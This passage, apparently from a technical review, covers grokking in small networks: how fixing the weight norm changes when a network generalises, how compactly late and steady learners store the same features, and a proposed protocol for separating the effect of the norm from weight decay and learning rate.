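The network generalised at every norm, so 54.6 is not a threshold that it has to cross. But the norm strongly affected how long generalisation took. Up to about 125 per cent of the natural value, each extra 10 per cent roughly doubled the time, and above that the time grew more slowly. At 71.0, no run with the lower learning rate had generalised by step 20,000. Truong and colleagues took this as proof that a high norm prevents generalisation, until they extended the runs to 30,000 steps. A few of the 16 seeds had still not generalised by then, but every seed did in a similar set of runs with a budget of 160,000 steps.

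They ran several controls:

- **Rescaling without changing the norm.** Holding the norm at its natural value involves the same correction at every step but caused no delay, so the rescaling itself is not to blame.
- **A single change.** Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm move freely altered the time by a factor of only 1.2, over a range from 70 to 130 per cent of the natural norm. The optimiser soon brought the norm back.
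- **The learning rate.** Between 46.4 and 71.0, the angle by which each AdamW step turns the weights shrinks by about a third. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened training by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2, which is far too little for a smaller turn to explain a delay 19 times as long.
- **Stronger weight decay.** Runs held below the natural norm generalised about as fast as free runs that reached the same norm through a larger λ. Truong and colleagues do not claim a separate effect there.

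They do claim one for norms above the natural value, arguing that no weight decay produces such slow, high-norm runs. That is doubtful, because the comparison used λ from 1 to 8, and their free runs at λ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, almost the same as the 62.8 in the table. A sweep of weaker weight decays would show whether the held runs are slower than free runs at that norm.

The rescaling also cancels almost all of the weight decay, because weight decay shrinks every matrix by the same factor. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, its only remaining effect is to make each step about 0.1 per cent larger relative to the weights. These networks therefore switched from memorised answers to the rule at a constant norm and with almost no effective weight decay, so the loss gradient must have driven the change. The frontier account would predict this if the rule has a lower training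 loss than the memorising solution at the same norm. The result also matches the fixed-norm training of Liu and colleagues.

It may also explain the delay. At a larger norm, the loss on the memorised answers is already very small, so changing the network's mechanism would reduce it less. But AdamW rescales small gradients, so it is unclear how much this should slow training. Truong and colleagues do not derive the exponential.

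The effect recurred on other moduli with nearly the same growth rate. For modulus 31, networks held at 85 per cent of the natural norm memorised but did not generalise within the budget, so the norm can also be too small. In a one-layer transformer without normalisation layers, the effect was steeper:

| Norm held at | Median steps to generalisation |
|---|---|
| 31.4 | 718 |
| 36.9 | 6,608 |
| 42.4 | 73,966 |
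| 44.3 | 99,920 |

With LayerNorm, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the time by at most a factor of about two. This fits the earlier point that the length of weights before a normalisation layer does not affect the output. On a parity task, where the label depends on a few bits of the input, holding the norm high had no more effect than weak weight decay would.

The experiment is good evidence that the norm affects when a network generalises, at least in small networks without normalisation. It provides much less evidence about which solution the network ends up learning. With 40 per cent of the table as training data, networks eventually learned the rule at every norm in all but the smallest task, so the norm did not change the final outcome in the other tasks. Changing the norm would be more informative near the critical dataset size, where it could change which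 solution wins, but Truong and colleagues did not test it there.

### The same features with different efficiency

A further complication is that more than one set of weights can generalise. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that generalised late with networks that generalised steadily. Both had the same data and architecture, and differed only in the scale of their starting weights. One task was addition modulo 113. The other was telling ordered from disordered 16 × 16 grids of magnetic spins, generated with the Ising model from physics.

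Both kinds of network learned the same features. On the spin grids, last-layer neurons tracked the grid's energy. In modular addition, each neuron responded mostly to one frequency, and a measure of this concentration was 0.43 for the late networks and 0.53 for the steady ones.

The networks differed in how compactly they stored these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted a growing share of the smallest weights in each layer and recorded how much they could delete before test accuracy fell. In modular addition, the steadily trained networks with the smallest starting weights stayed accurate through the most deletion. They also had the highest training loss, and the relation between training loss and tolerance for deletion was nearly linear. One such network, trained with a larger weight decay, lost only 5 per cent of its accuracy when 95 per cent of its weights were deleted. Raising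 that weight decay by another 30 per cent stopped the networks from learning at all.

This trade-off resembles the frontier between training loss and weight norm, but with the number of weights a network can do without in place of the norm. However, it was missing among the late networks and on the spin grids, and it disappeared in modular addition when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. Compressibility also did not correlate with test loss. Two networks can therefore compute the same rule with very different efficiency, and the more efficient one need not generalise better. A researcher who records only norms could mistake a more compact version of a rule for a different rule, so the features need checking as well.

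### A test protocol

The following design separates the effect of the norm from those of weight decay, learning rate and chance. It assumes a network without normalisation layers. In a network that has them, the design applies to the weights after the last normalisation layer, and the effects should be weaker.

1. **Fix the measurements in advance.** Decide which weights count towards the norm, what test accuracy counts as generalising, and how to recognise the mechanism. For modular addition, that could be the share of the logits that comes from a few frequencies.
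2. **Choose three training sets.** Take one well below the estimated critical size, one near it and one well above. With plenty of data, the experiment can only reveal a change in timing.
3. **Train at least ten seeds to memorisation and save everything.** Include the optimiser's running averages. Every later run for a seed starts from this saved state, so comparisons within a seed are not affected by its luck.
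4. **Continue each seed in several ways.** Leave one run alone as a control. Hold the norm at its natural value and at 85, 115 and 130 per cent of it. Rescale another run once to each of these norms and release it. In a final run, set λ to zero and let the norm move freely.
5. **Repeat the held runs with an adjusted learning rate.** Under AdamW, change it in proportion to the norm, so that each step turns the weights by about the same angle.
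6. **Check the arithmetic.** Count the training examples whose computed loss is exactly zero. If there are many, repeat the run with 64-bit numbers before concluding anything from a failure to generalise. If the starting weights are very large, it can also help to start the last layer at zero, as Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo did to keep training stable in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024).
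7. **Allow for long delays.** Give the high-norm runs at least ten times the steps of the control, and report runs that have not generalised as unfinished.
8. **Record the normalised margin under cross-entropy.** Under squared error, compare norms at equal training loss instead.

The results bear on the claims as follows:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Runs generalise with the norm held constant | The norm does not have to fall |
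| Runs generalise at λ = 0 with a rising norm and a rising normalised margin | The raw norm is misleading, but efficiency may still matter |
| Runs generalise at λ = 0 under squared error with a larger norm at equal loss | Something other than a smaller norm drives the change |
| A held norm changes the time but not the final mechanism | The norm affects speed only |
| A held norm changes the final mechanism near the critical size, in most seeds and after long training | The norm helps to decide which solution the network learns |
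| Only the runs with an unadjusted learning rate differ | The size of the steps relative to the weights is responsible |
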